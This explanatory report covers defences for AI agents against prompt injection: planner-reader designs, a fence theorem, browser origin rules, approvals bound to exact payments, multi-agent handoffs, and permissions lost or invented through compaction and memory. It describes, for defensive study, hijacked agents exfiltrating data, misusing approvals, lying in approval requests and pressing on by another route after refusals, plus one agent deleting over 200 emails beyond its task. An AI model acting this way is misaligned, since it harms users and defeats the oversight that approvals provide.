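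One check compares the screen with the page's underlying code, and another uses a second model to verify the answer from the model that reads the screen. In tests, some attacks got past each check, and making the checks stricter blocked more legitimate work. A planner can still limit the consequences by leaving payments and other serious actions out of branches that depend only on what the screen appears to show.

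The main results involve different models and tests, so the rows below show what each design gave up rather than which is best:

| Design | Model and test | Attack success | Useful work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | o3, AgentDojo | None within its intended scope | 77%, compared with 84% undefended | About 2.8 times the tokens |
| Progent, as repeated by Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, part of AgentDojo | 25.8% to 4.2% | 45.2% to 27.1% | About 15 times the model calls |
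| PACE | GPT-5.6 Luna, AgentDojo | 100% to 8.1% in the worst attack group | 73.8% to 72.1% | Staff must describe every tool's effects |
| CaMeL for computer use | Claude Sonnet 4.5, OSWorld | Can't add actions, but can steer between branches | 28% of previously solved tasks on the first attempt, 57% with five | About 1.9 times the tokens |

### What an injection adds

Benchmarks can show that particular attacks failed, but not that every attack will fail. A proof could show that, but only if someone first defines what the agent must not do. The traditional definition of secrecy requires that nothing an outsider sees depends on private data. This would rule out an assistant that replies to meeting requests with its user's free times, even though the user wants it to.

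In November 2026, Dongol applied relative security to AI agents. Other researchers had introduced the idea for processors that run instructions before knowing whether they are needed. For an agent, it means that an injection reveals nothing that the task itself couldn't reveal. The definition compares the real agent with a hypothetical reference agent that follows the same plan under the same reference monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content.

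To make this precise, take two possible values of a secret, s₁ and s₂, such as two account numbers. The agent leaks the pair (s₁, s₂) if an attacker can send the same content in both cases and see different results. The real agent is relatively secure if

leaks(real agent) ⊆ leaks(reference agent)

The symbol ⊆ means that every pair on the left is also on the right. Both agents must start with the same stored data, but the attacker may send the reference agent different content.

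| Task | What the injection makes the agent do | What the reference agent can reveal | Relatively secure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize an email | Send a private account number to the attacker | Nothing | No |
| Summarize an email, with web access removed when the agent reads it | Try the same, but the monitor refuses | Nothing | Yes |
| Send the calendar to anyone who requests a meeting | Send the calendar without a meeting request | The calendar | Yes |
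| Same, with a password reset code in memory | Send the reset code too | Only the calendar | No |

In the third case, the agent disobeys Dana, who authorized replies only to meeting requests. The definition allows this because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by requesting a meeting. The definition covers only leaks, not injections that make the agent delete a file or pay the wrong supplier.

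Another gap in the basic definition is that it can accept an injection that reveals more than the task allows. Suppose a task lets an outsider guess a four-digit PIN once, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and tells them whether the guess was right. An injection that reveals the whole PIN still counts as secure, because for any two PINs, some guess would tell them apart. Dongol also gives a stricter version that rejects this injection by requiring that the matching input to the reference agent not depend on the secret.

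### The fence theorem

Dongol's main result concerns a fence, a simple defense in which the monitor permanently removes every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. The fence theorem proves that an agent with this defense is relatively secure for every plan, even if its model follows injected instructions.

The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent:

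1. Before the first untrusted read, there is no injection to obey, so both agents do the same things.
2. At that read, the monitor removes the dangerous tools from both agents.
3. When the real agent carries out a step of the plan, the reference agent does the same. Their monitors are in the same state and give the same answer.
4. When the real agent tries an injected call, the monitor silently refuses and doesn't change its own state. The reference agent waits.

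The attacker sees the same messages from both agents, so the injection reveals nothing new. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the theorem. It also satisfies the stricter definition that handles the PIN example.

The theorem holds under several assumptions, and a designer has to check each one against the real system:

- Trusted software runs the plan, and every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor.
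- Each injection produces a single tool call. If it can run a whole program, the agent also needs a sandbox that stops the program from changing the plan's data.
- The model's decision about when to obey doesn't depend on a secret or on the monitor's earlier answers.
- The attacker can see the contents and order of messages, but not their exact timing or the monitor's refusals. The basic result also compares only runs in which the attacker receives the same number of messages between reads.
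- Tools don't return content that depends on the agent's query. This excludes a search engine that the attacker controls.
- The run ends. For an agent that keeps going, the model must not obey injections forever without returning to the plan.

The timing of the fence matters. If an agent reads an email and then a private file before losing its email tool, an injection in the email can make it send the file while it still has the tool. Removing the tool after the agent reads the email but before it reads the file isn't enough if the agent already has private data in memory from earlier work. An agent that handles a series of emails can get its tools back for each new one only in a fresh session that keeps nothing from the last.

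A fence also stops legitimate work, since an agent that loses its email tool after reading a message can't reply to it. A monitor that refuses every call would satisfy the definition, so an office has to test separately whether the agent can still do its job. Fences suit tasks such as summarizing, where the agent doesn't need to contact anyone after reading.

### Keeping websites apart in agentic browsers

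Web browsers have long kept websites apart through the same-origin policy. A page from one site generally can't read a user's data on another, even when both are open in the same browser. An agent built into the browser can undo this separation, because it reads pages from many sites into one conversation and can act on all of them.

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how the company exploited several unnamed agentic browsers. It says four zones should stay apart: the agent's conversation, the outside servers that run the model, each website the user visits, and the rest of the internet. In the company's tests, a malicious page could get the agent to collect private data from a site where the user was logged in and send it elsewhere, because the agent's requests automatically used the browser's cookies.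 A passkey doesn't prevent this, because the user has already signed in.

The simplest remedy is to run the agent in a separate browser without the user's cookies, history or stored data, which leaves little for a malicious page to steal. But the agent then can't check orders or book a trip through the user's account unless the user signs in again there. A company could instead build a narrow tool for each service, though it might need dozens of them.

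Trail of Bits proposes a more flexible rule, based on the same-origin policy. The browser lists the origin of every page and file that enters the agent's conversation:

- If the list is empty, the agent may contact any site.
- If it has one origin, the agent may contact only that one.
- If it has more than one, the agent may not contact any site, because nobody can tell which page influenced it.

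After reading a supplier's website, for example, the agent could open other pages on that site but couldn't enter Dana's city portal. This would stop the cross-site attacks but also prevent the agent from comparing prices at two shops in one conversation. Search results come from many sites, so Trail of Bits would allow a search only before the agent has read anything.

The rule doesn't separate different users of the same site. On a social network, a stranger's message and Dana's private conversations have the same origin. Trail of Bits showed that a malicious Instagram message could make an agent look up contact names and message snippets, which it could then send through Instagram's own chat. To stop this, the browser would need to have separate permissions for reading and sending, or block the agent from sending after it reads a stranger's message.

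### Where the separation breaks down

Some tasks require the agent to act on what a stranger wrote. If Dana says, "If this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar," a planner can ask the reader for only a yes or no and a date, and allow only one calendar entry. A malicious email can then create a false meeting but can't send files. If Dana says, "Do whatever this email asks," no planner can write the plan without reading the email. Some systems ask the user to approve such actions, but a tired user may approve a harmful one. Narisetty and colleagues call these tasks the deepest open problem in the field.

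Labels are reliable only if the data was labeled correctly at the start. If Dana copies a paragraph from an email into her own request, most systems will treat it as her instruction. A calendar may look like the city's own data but contain invitations from outsiders. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. Treating it as untrusted would be safer, but the system would then refuse more legitimate actions until someone added the missing labels.

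Information can also leak without being written in a message. Suppose an agent's plan is to send an outsider "1" if the reader answers yes and "0" if it answers no. The reader can see Dana's private notes, and a hidden instruction makes its answer depend on them. Neither "1" nor "0" is confidential, so a check of the message's label lets both through, but each message reveals one bit about the notes. Twenty such messages could reveal a six-digit code, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels the conditions behind each action and is meant to close this channel, but its developers demonstrated two other side channels against the system. Timing and visible error messages can also reveal information.

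None of these designs prevents an agent from giving its user false information, and CaMeL explicitly leaves this problem out of scope. If Dana receives a forged invoice with new bank details for North Paving, the agent may summarize it accurately without breaking any rule, and she may then change the bank details herself. The software can show her that the new details came from an outside email, but she still has to call North Paving on the number already on file to check them.

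## Approvals that cover one exact action

Many agents ask a person for approval before they send money, delete files or write to outsiders. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 agent systems in commercial use relied on some form of approval. But if Dana approves "a payment," a hijacked agent can use her approval for a different payment.

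Suppose the agent asks Dana to approve North Paving's invoice 4471, for $18,200. Her approval has to fix at least five details:

| Detail | What a hijacked agent could do if the approval left it out |
|---|---|
| Action: pay | Change the supplier's bank details instead |
| Recipient: the account number on file | Pay the attacker |
| Amount: $18,200 | Pay $182,000 |
| Time: the next 15 minutes | Wait until the city has cancelled the invoice, then pay it |
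| Use: once | Pay the invoice twice |

### Approving a tool or a call

Dongol also compared two versions of an agent that reads an email, gets Alice's approval for a reply and sends it. The agent's memory holds private data that the task doesn't involve sending, and the email contains a hidden instruction to send that data to the attacker.

In the version called Tool Approval, Alice's approval allows the next use of the "send" tool, whatever the message. The model obeys the hidden instruction after Alice approves her reply but before the agent sends it. The monitor finds an unused approval and lets the model send the private data. That uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks Alice's reply. The log looks normal because it shows one approval and one message.

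In Call Approval, Alice approves the exact text of her reply. The monitor refuses the injected message, and the approval remains available for the reply. Dongol proves that every approved reply eventually goes out and nothing else does, provided the injections only try to send messages and the model doesn't obey them forever.

Timing can still leak a little information. If the private data is identical to the approved reply, the injected message matches the approval and goes out one step early. Suppose the attacker asks Alice which day suits her, and she replies "Tuesday." If the private data is the day of a confidential board meeting, the attacker can infer from an early reply that the meeting is also on Tuesday. Each approval can reveal only one such yes-or-no fact, and ordinary network delays would probably hide it. An office still worried about this could release approved messages at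 fixed times.

### Signing one call with a passkey

Kodathala and colleagues built a system that ties each approval to one call. Its gateway, a reference monitor, runs on a separate computer that the agent can't control.

1. The agent sends the gateway the call it wants to make.
2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form, so that the same call always gives the same hash, and computes h = SHA-256(call).
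3. The gateway shows the details on Dana's phone. If she agrees, her passkey signs a challenge made from that hash:

   challenge = SHA-256(label, h, approval number, one-time number, standing permission)

The last item is empty unless Dana also chooses to allow similar calls later.
4. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and runs its own stored copy of the call. If the agent submits the call again with a different account number, the hash no longer matches and the gateway rejects it.

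This signature shows that someone used Dana's key to approve one particular payment, which a sign-in does not show. An auditor can verify the signature later with her public key.

Most existing agent software offers less. The researchers examined ten agent runtimes, the programs that run a model and its tools. In four of the eight approval mechanisms where they could test binding, someone could change the action after it was approved. Three mechanisms prevented this, and one partly did. In five mechanisms, an approval worked twice if the software returned to an earlier saved state. These results describe the default approval features, and a careful developer can close some of the gaps.

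In the researchers' tests, swapping the arguments or replaying an approval always worked against approvals that weren't tied to a specific call, and never worked against their gateway. They designed both the gateway and the tests, but the result is believable because comparing two hashes is simple.

### Payment codes that fit one payment

European banks have for years followed the same principle, which EU rules call dynamic linking. Article 5 of those rules, *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires banks to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and the bank may accept it only for that amount and payee.

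A bank can do this with the HMAC described earlier, using a key K that it shares with the customer's device:

code = six digits taken from HMAC(K, amount ‖ payee's account ‖ one-time number)

If a fraudster obtains a code approving a payment of €18,200 to North Paving and tries to use it to pay his own account, the bank computes a different code and refuses the payment. A random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of matching. By contrast, the fraudster could use an ordinary one-time code for any payment.

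Practical details can weaken the rule. Someone who wrote to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, pointed out that some hardware tokens accept only digits, so they can't compute a code over an account number that contains letters. If a token used only the last four digits, about one account in 10,000 would give the same code. Companies also pay in batches, and the EBA has also been asked whether the payer must be made aware of every payee. The code must match the batch's total and its payees, but if Dana sees only the total for 60 payments, she can approve the batch without noticing that someone has already swapped one account.

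Secure Payment Confirmation, a W3C specification that builds on WebAuthn, has the browser show the amount and payee in its own window. The passkey then signs those details along with the challenge. The bank still has to compare the signed details with the payment it is about to make, because the website supplies the payee's name.

Official fraud figures support strong customer authentication for cards. The EBA (2025) and the European Central Bank counted €4.2 billion in payment fraud across the European Economic Area in 2024, about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the area, where the law doesn't require this authentication, though part of that gap may exist because foreign merchants are riskier for other reasons. The figures start in 2022, two years after the requirement took effect, so they don't give a clean before-and-after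 comparison. They also cover the whole package, which includes a second sign-in factor, so they can't be used to isolate the effect of dynamic linking.

The benefit is less clear for credit transfers, the ordinary bank transfers that companies use to pay invoices. Losses rose 16% in 2024, to €2.2 billion. Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit 2.5bn* (2025) notes that authenticated transfers can have higher fraud rates than unauthenticated ones, probably because banks authenticate large and risky payments more consistently.

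### Checking the payee's name

A payer can't tell from a code tied to an account number whose account it is. Since October 2025, banks have had to offer a free name check for euro transfers, according to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025). The payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name fits the account. The possible results are a match, a close match (returned with the registered name), no match, and verification not possible.

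The quality of a forged invoice doesn't affect this check, as long as the name comes from the office's own supplier records. If Dana copies the name from the invoice, a fraudster can write "please pay our collections partner, JT Services" and give the details of a real account in that name, and the bank will report a match.

Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, processed 57.4 million requests for these checks between October 2025 and February 2026. In France, Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* reports a full or partial match in 80% of 180 million checks in the first month, which leaves about 36 million without one. Nearly all of those were probably typing errors, trading names or failed lookups, since even a 1% fraud rate would mean 360,000 attempts in a month. Payers will therefore see many harmless warnings. The number of transfers hardly changed, which suggests that most payers either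 corrected the name or carried on. These counts don't measure how much fraud the checks prevented.

### What the approver reads

Binding doesn't help if Dana approves the wrong payment. In many systems, the agent writes the request she reads, so she is again judging whether text sounds right.

Suppose a forged version of invoice 4471 gives new bank details, and hidden instructions in it have taken over the agent. Dana could see the resulting payment in two ways:

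| | Summary written by the agent | Card made from the actual payment request |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | "North Paving, as usual" | Account ending 7730 |
| Amount | "$18,200 for invoice 4471" | $18,200.00 |
| City's records | Not mentioned | The account on file for North Paving ends in 2216. First payment to this account. |
| Agent's explanation | The entire message | Left out, or hidden and marked as unverified |

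Dana has no reason to reject the summary, but the card shows the change because ordinary software compares the payment with the supplier record. If the card showed only "7730," Dana would have to remember the old number to notice the change. If someone had already changed the supplier record, as in Baltimore, the two numbers would match. The card should therefore also show when the account on file last changed, and any change to that account should need its own approval.

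Kodathala and colleagues replayed AgentDojo attacks with an agent that lied about what it was doing. When a simulated approver compared the request with the user's task, attacks succeeded 54% of the time if the agent wrote the request and 3% if the gateway did. Another simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen. For this approver, the gateway's card made no difference until the researchers removed the explanation. The approvers were programs with assumed habits, so these results show how much useful information each display contains, not how often people would use it.

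The researchers also tested 15 language models as approvers, because some companies already let a model approve an agent's actions. The models caught 30% of attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when shown the card, compared with none when shown the description. Most of those refusals were due to dummy text used in place of real documents, and excluding them lowers the refusal rate to about 2%.

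Removing the agent's explanation made no measurable difference to these models, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a different result for Claude Code's automated reviewer. That reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Adding them made it worse at catching unauthorized actions. For a payment, the explanation adds little that Dana needs, so leaving it out seems safer.

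A card can also show too little. In one simulation, a card that showed only the payee and amount let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% for the full card, because it hid details such as an extra recipient on an email.

The card also has to appear where the agent can't alter it. An agent that operates Dana's computer through the screen might cover the window or click "approve" itself, but it can't do that on her phone. In the tests, a phone offered no measurable benefit over a trusted window on the agent's computer, but no test let the attacker tamper with that window. Even on a phone, the passkey signs the challenge without displaying it, so Dana has to trust the gateway's page to show the call she is signing.

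### How carefully people check

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a command, or because plans more often need changes.

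An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives more direct evidence. During a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, though the testers who reached 50 may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Even 17% is poor protection, although the testers weren't working on their own projects and so had less reason to be careful than most users.

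Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for turning that reviewer on by default. In an earlier test, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 unauthorized actions from real sessions. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Approval requests are frequent and often hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

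Asking people for fewer approvals doesn't automatically make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a scripted, simulated day, in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

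| How the system decided when to ask | Average requests per person | Excess actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Every time | 18.0 | 40% |
| When a model thought it necessary | 10.0 | 46% |
| According to rules the user had set | 10.9 | 67% |

Users who set their own rules chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the resulting requests. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, though the study doesn't establish why. The study also used no real money, and some of the excess actions were things a user might welcome, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. It included only 18 actions, so it can't show what happens after hundreds of requests, when reducing their number might help more.

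A sandbox, which confines what a program can reach, can reduce approval requests without depending on the user's attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. Inside a correctly configured sandbox, the agent can work without asking because it can't reach anything important. "Always allow" buttons also reduce requests, but by giving the agent more authority.

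A hijacked agent can also exploit fatigue by asking again and again. If Dana wrongly approves one bad request in five, three tries give the agent a 49% chance of getting one approved (1 − 0.8³). Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on repeated requests in any of the seven runtimes where they could test for one. Their own gateway allows one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. In simulations, this reduced the success rate of flooding from 100% to between 45% and 60%, which is far too high for large payments.

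A refusal should also cover more than the exact call that was refused. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described refusing several requests and then seeing the agent continue by another route. After repeated refusals, the software should stop the task until Dana restarts it.

### A second approver

The dual-signature rule, also called dual control, adds little if both people check carelessly. If each person independently caught only 13.6% of dangerous requests, as the testers did, the pair would catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²), and fewer if both relied on the same forged invoice.

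The Anthropic experiment shows how little an inattentive reviewer can add. The testers refused only six commands that the automated reviewer had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automated reviewer alone.

The second approver should therefore check something different from the first, using separate evidence. Dana could check the invoice against the order while a colleague confirms the bank details by calling the supplier on the number already on file. Each should sign the same hash with their own key, so that nobody can change the payment between the two approvals. The software should also refuse a second approval from the person who made the request. This takes two people's time, so it suits changes of bank details and large payments better than routine bills.

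### When to ask and when to set a limit

An approval is most useful when the action is hard to undo, requests are rare enough for the approver to read each one, and the approver can check something the software can't. For frequent actions that can do only limited harm, a limit set in advance works better because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

| Action | Control |
|---|---|
| Look up an invoice or draft a reply | Allow without asking |
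| Pay a small bill to an account already on file | Allow within a limit per payment and per day |
| Make a larger payment or pay a new account | Ask for approval of the exact payment |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Ask two people, after a callback |
| Raise the agent's own limits | Give the agent no way to do it |

Suppose the office pays 60 bills a day, and 55 of them are under $1,000 and go to suppliers on file. If the agent may pay these without Dana's approval, up to a total of $30,000 a day, she has five requests to read instead of 60. A hijacked agent could misspend at most $30,000 a day, all of it with known suppliers. In the tests by Kodathala and colleagues, a limit on the total blocked every attempt to get a large payment through by splitting it into small ones, while every attempt succeeded without the limit.

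The researchers also simulated approvers who became less careful with each request. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time when the system asked about everything and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Which policy did better depended on the level of fatigue they assumed, so the simulation can't show how often to ask. Under the narrower policy, most successful attacks came from actions that no longer needed approval, so an office has to limit those actions by other means.

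### When the payer is deceived

Binding an approval to one exact payment does not help when Dana knows exactly what she is paying but is wrong about why the payment is due. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports that manipulation of the payer was the dominant type of credit-transfer fraud in nearly all reporting countries. The EBA found that customers bore about 85% of credit-transfer fraud losses in 2024, mainly because of such scams.

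For example, a fraudster could register a company, get it onto the city's supplier list and bill for road repairs that never happened. The name would match the account, the card on Dana's phone would describe the payment accurately, and her signature would cover that payment. To catch the fraud, she would need evidence that the city owes the money, such as an order that predates the invoice and confirmation from a city inspector who saw the finished road. A private customer who sends savings to a fake investment scheme usually has no such records to check.

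## Agents that act through other agents or deal with outside services

Companies often divide a job among several AI agents, with one coordinating the others. Securing each agent separately doesn't secure the group, because text that one agent handles as data can reach the next agent as an instruction. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues showed this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026) with three agents that all ran CaMeL, the defense in which a planner writes the steps before the agent reads anything from outside.

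### A hijack that crosses from one agent to another

In one test, a coordinator could call on a database agent and a messaging agent that could send Slack messages and email. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email its contents to an outside address.

1. A user asked the coordinator to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack.
2. The coordinator got the records from the database agent. Neither agent's planner saw the records, so both agents kept to their plans.
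3. The coordinator's reader summarized the records. The coordinator then pasted the summary into a request to send it to Julie and passed the whole text to the messaging agent.
4. The messaging agent treated all of this text as its user's request. Its planner therefore read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any group of two or more agents has this weakness if one of them can read untrusted content and the agents are free to put one result into the next request.

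Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request separate channels for instructions and data. In simplified form, the coordinator would write:

`messenger(message="Send the attached summary to Julie on Slack", data={"summary": summary})`

The messaging agent's planner reads only the message. The software that runs the plan rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels as it passes between agents. Julie may still receive a summary that contains the planted instruction, but the instruction can't add an email.

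The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divided the tools among two to four specialized agents under a coordinator. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent secured separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

The 0.2% rate probably understates the danger of securing agents one by one. The attacks came from a benchmark for single agents, but all those that got past CaMeL did so at a handover between agents. An attacker who knew about this gap would target it. The zero result is also uncertain, since 949 failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4% for each model. The better argument for multi-CaMeL is that its rule blocks this route regardless of the text's content. The current software enforces the rule imperfectly because it can miss cases where an untrusted condition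 indirectly determines a value.

Most of the drop in task success comes from CaMeL itself. On 112 tasks from an industrial benchmark, securing each agent alone lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and separating the channels lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Many tasks failed because a result showed that another step was needed and the fixed plan didn't include it. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the coordinator continued without detecting the mismatch. An accounts office would want ordinary software to check that the dates match.

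The proof covers agents arranged in a tree, where each one takes requests from a single coordinator. Agents that talk as equals or share memory need further rules.

### When a summary becomes the user's request

A similar problem can arise inside one agent. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the agent's software has a model summarize it and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, can lose a restriction. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites a February 2026 case in which an email agent lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting, then deleted more than 200 messages it had only been asked to review.

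Compaction can also create a permission that nobody gave. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Every time, the software inserted the summary as if it were a message from the user. Progent, which checks tool calls against rules written for each task, takes those rules from the user's latest message, so after compaction it can take them from a summary that includes a stranger's text.

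In one experiment, the user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice came from an attacker and stated a different account, as plain information with no instruction to the agent. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The rules based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases. The rules based on the user's own words never did. (Progent normally writes its rules once per session. The researchers had it write new ones for each request, because with the original rules the agent completed only 7 of 60 later tasks, compared with 41.)

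A better summarizer wouldn't solve this. The models that wrote the summaries flagged planted instructions almost every time, but rarely flagged a false account number that looked like ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any software that sees only the text and not who wrote it:

p(real) − p(forged) ≤ D

Here p(real) is the probability that the software allows a payment based on a genuine record, and p(forged) is the probability that it allows one based on a forged record. D measures how well the best possible test could tell genuine records from forged ones, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the forgery is perfect, D is 0, so the software must allow payments based on forged records as often as those based on genuine ones.

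Their solution is to let the agent read the summary but base its permissions only on the user's own messages:

1. When a message arrives from the user, the software adds a tag computed with a secret key, much like the HMAC in a macaroon. The tag covers the text and its position in the conversation.
2. At compaction, the software copies these messages unchanged and computes another tag over the complete list.
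3. Before writing new rules, it checks that nobody has altered, reordered or left out a message. If a check fails, the agent gets no permissions.

Checking for missing messages matters because a missing one could read "cancel that payment." In 40 attacked sessions, the attacker's action succeeded seven times with rules based on the summary. It never succeeded with this method while the agent worked from the summary. Completed user tasks rose from nine to 19, but only when the software also stopped presenting the summary as the user's message. The method doesn't help if the user says "pay whatever account the notice gives," because the user has then agreed to any account in the notice.

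OpenAI has fixed part of the problem. Since October 15, 2026, the automated reviewer in Codex has treated summaries as the assistant's words. When Fei and colleagues rewrote a summary to say that the user wanted to pay the attacker, the earlier version of the reviewer approved 5 of 33 payments and the new one approved none.

### Permissions stored in memory

Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next, and those notes can misstate permissions even without an attacker. In an example from Cerruti and colleagues, a manager allows a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches. A purchasing record later lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments." That category enters the agent's memory, and the agent orders refreshments.

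The researchers tested seven models as note-takers. When a model updated structured notes after each batch of messages, it wrongly recorded up to 45.4% of the unauthorized requests as permitted. Agents acted on such a false permission 99.0% of the time. Overall, agents carried out 27.7% of unauthorized requests with these notes, but only 0.8% when the model wrote the notes from the full history at once. Rebuilding the notes from the full history after every third batch lowered this rate to 4.3%. In a smaller test, though, two ordinary updates after a rebuild raised it from 2.5% to 48.1%.

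Notes may also omit who said something. "The user lives in Seattle" looks the same in memory whether it came from the user or from a stranger's document. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that this omission gave claims more authority than their source allowed in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. The other avoided this only because it stored none of the unauthorized claims. Labeling each note with the authority of its source reduced unauthorized actions from 16.9% to 0.0%. Agents completed only about 40% of legitimate tasks with or without the labels.

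A source label wouldn't have prevented the refreshments order if the agent's memory had contained the manager's original permission but not the later change. It is safer to keep permissions out of the agent's memory. The agent's notes may record that Dana raised the spending limit, but the payment service should use the limit in its own records.

### Letting an agent use someone's account

An outside service can't inspect an agent's memory or the conversation behind a request. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (2026), the payments writer David Birch asks merchants how they will know who placed the next order they receive. He reports that shopping is the most common use of Meta's personal agent Muse, and that purchases average more than $200.

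Suppose Dana wants two concert tickets that go on sale on Friday at 10:00, when she will be in a meeting. She asks her personal agent to buy them for at most $240.

The simplest way for Dana to give an agent access to her ticket-site account is to give it her password or let it use a browser in which she is signed in. The site then can't tell the agent from Dana. A hijacked agent could change her delivery address or resell her other tickets. To withdraw its access, she would have to change her password and end every open session.

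The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, wants to replace this arrangement. One of its working groups is developing ways for agents to sign in for users without holding their credentials, according to the alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the alliance, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that each agent needs a verifiable identity, each transaction needs limits set by a person, and that person must be able to withdraw the agent's authority at any time.

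### Signing the agent's web requests

Programs already identify themselves to websites with a line of text called the User-Agent, but any program can copy that line. In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose adding standard fields for the agent's identity, the person it represents and its purpose. Without a signature, these fields would be as easy to fake as the User-Agent.

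The IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a general method for signing web requests, RFC 9421, in 2024. In 2025 it formed a working group on applying such signatures to bots and agents. The agent's company publishes a public key at its own web address. When the agent contacts a ticket site, for example, it signs parts of each request, such as the site's address and an expiry time, and the site verifies the signature with the published key. Another site can't reuse the request because the signature covers the address.

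The ticket site can tell from the signature which company's agent is calling. The signature doesn't show that Dana asked for tickets, and a hijacked agent's requests carry the same valid signature.

### Delegated access tokens

The ticket site can use OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens, to confirm that the agent is acting for Dana. The agent sends Dana to the site, where she signs in with her passkey and approves a list of permissions. The site then gives the agent an access token, so the agent never handles her passkey.

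The site may rely on other services, such as one that reserves seats. With token exchange, an OAuth extension from 2020, it can swap the agent's token for a narrower one. In simplified form, the new token might contain:

`user: Dana | acting for her: ShopAgent | may: reserve seats | valid at: seat service | expires: 10:15`

Naming both Dana and the agent lets the seat service apply different rules to the agent and record which of them acted. In an October 2025 white paper, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard built on OAuth, favored this kind of explicit delegation over agents posing as their users.

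Token exchange is starting to appear in products for agents. FusionAuth, a company that sells sign-in software, added it in October, according to The IT Nerd's *FusionAuth 1.70 Lets Companies Securely Open Their Apps to Customers' AI Agents* (2026). Companies can restrict the permissions in each exchange, and the software records every attempt and its outcome. A service can also attach a statement of what it intends to do. An auditor should treat that statement as an unverified claim, because a hijacked agent could supply a false one.

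### Signed payment mandates

A token that allows purchases may not specify which ones. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorized. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes a checkout mandate, which covers what to buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how to pay. Both start "open," with limits but no particular purchase, and become "closed" when they apply to one final cart and amount.

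Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, reports that the latest version supports purchases while the user is away, such as buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale. Dana's purchase could work like this:

1. On Thursday, her phone shows the limits: two tickets to this concert from this site, at most $240 in total, on her usual card, before noon on Friday. She approves them with her fingerprint, which creates the open mandates.
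2. On Friday at 10:00, the agent finds two seats at $110 each, and the site prepares a cart for $220.
3. The agent closes the mandates for that cart and amount.
4. The site and the card issuer check that the closed mandates fit the limits Dana approved, and the issuer releases the payment.

If the seats cost $130 each, the $260 total exceeds the limit and the issuer should refuse. The issuer also has to record that the agent has used the mandate, or a hijacked agent could buy tickets twice.

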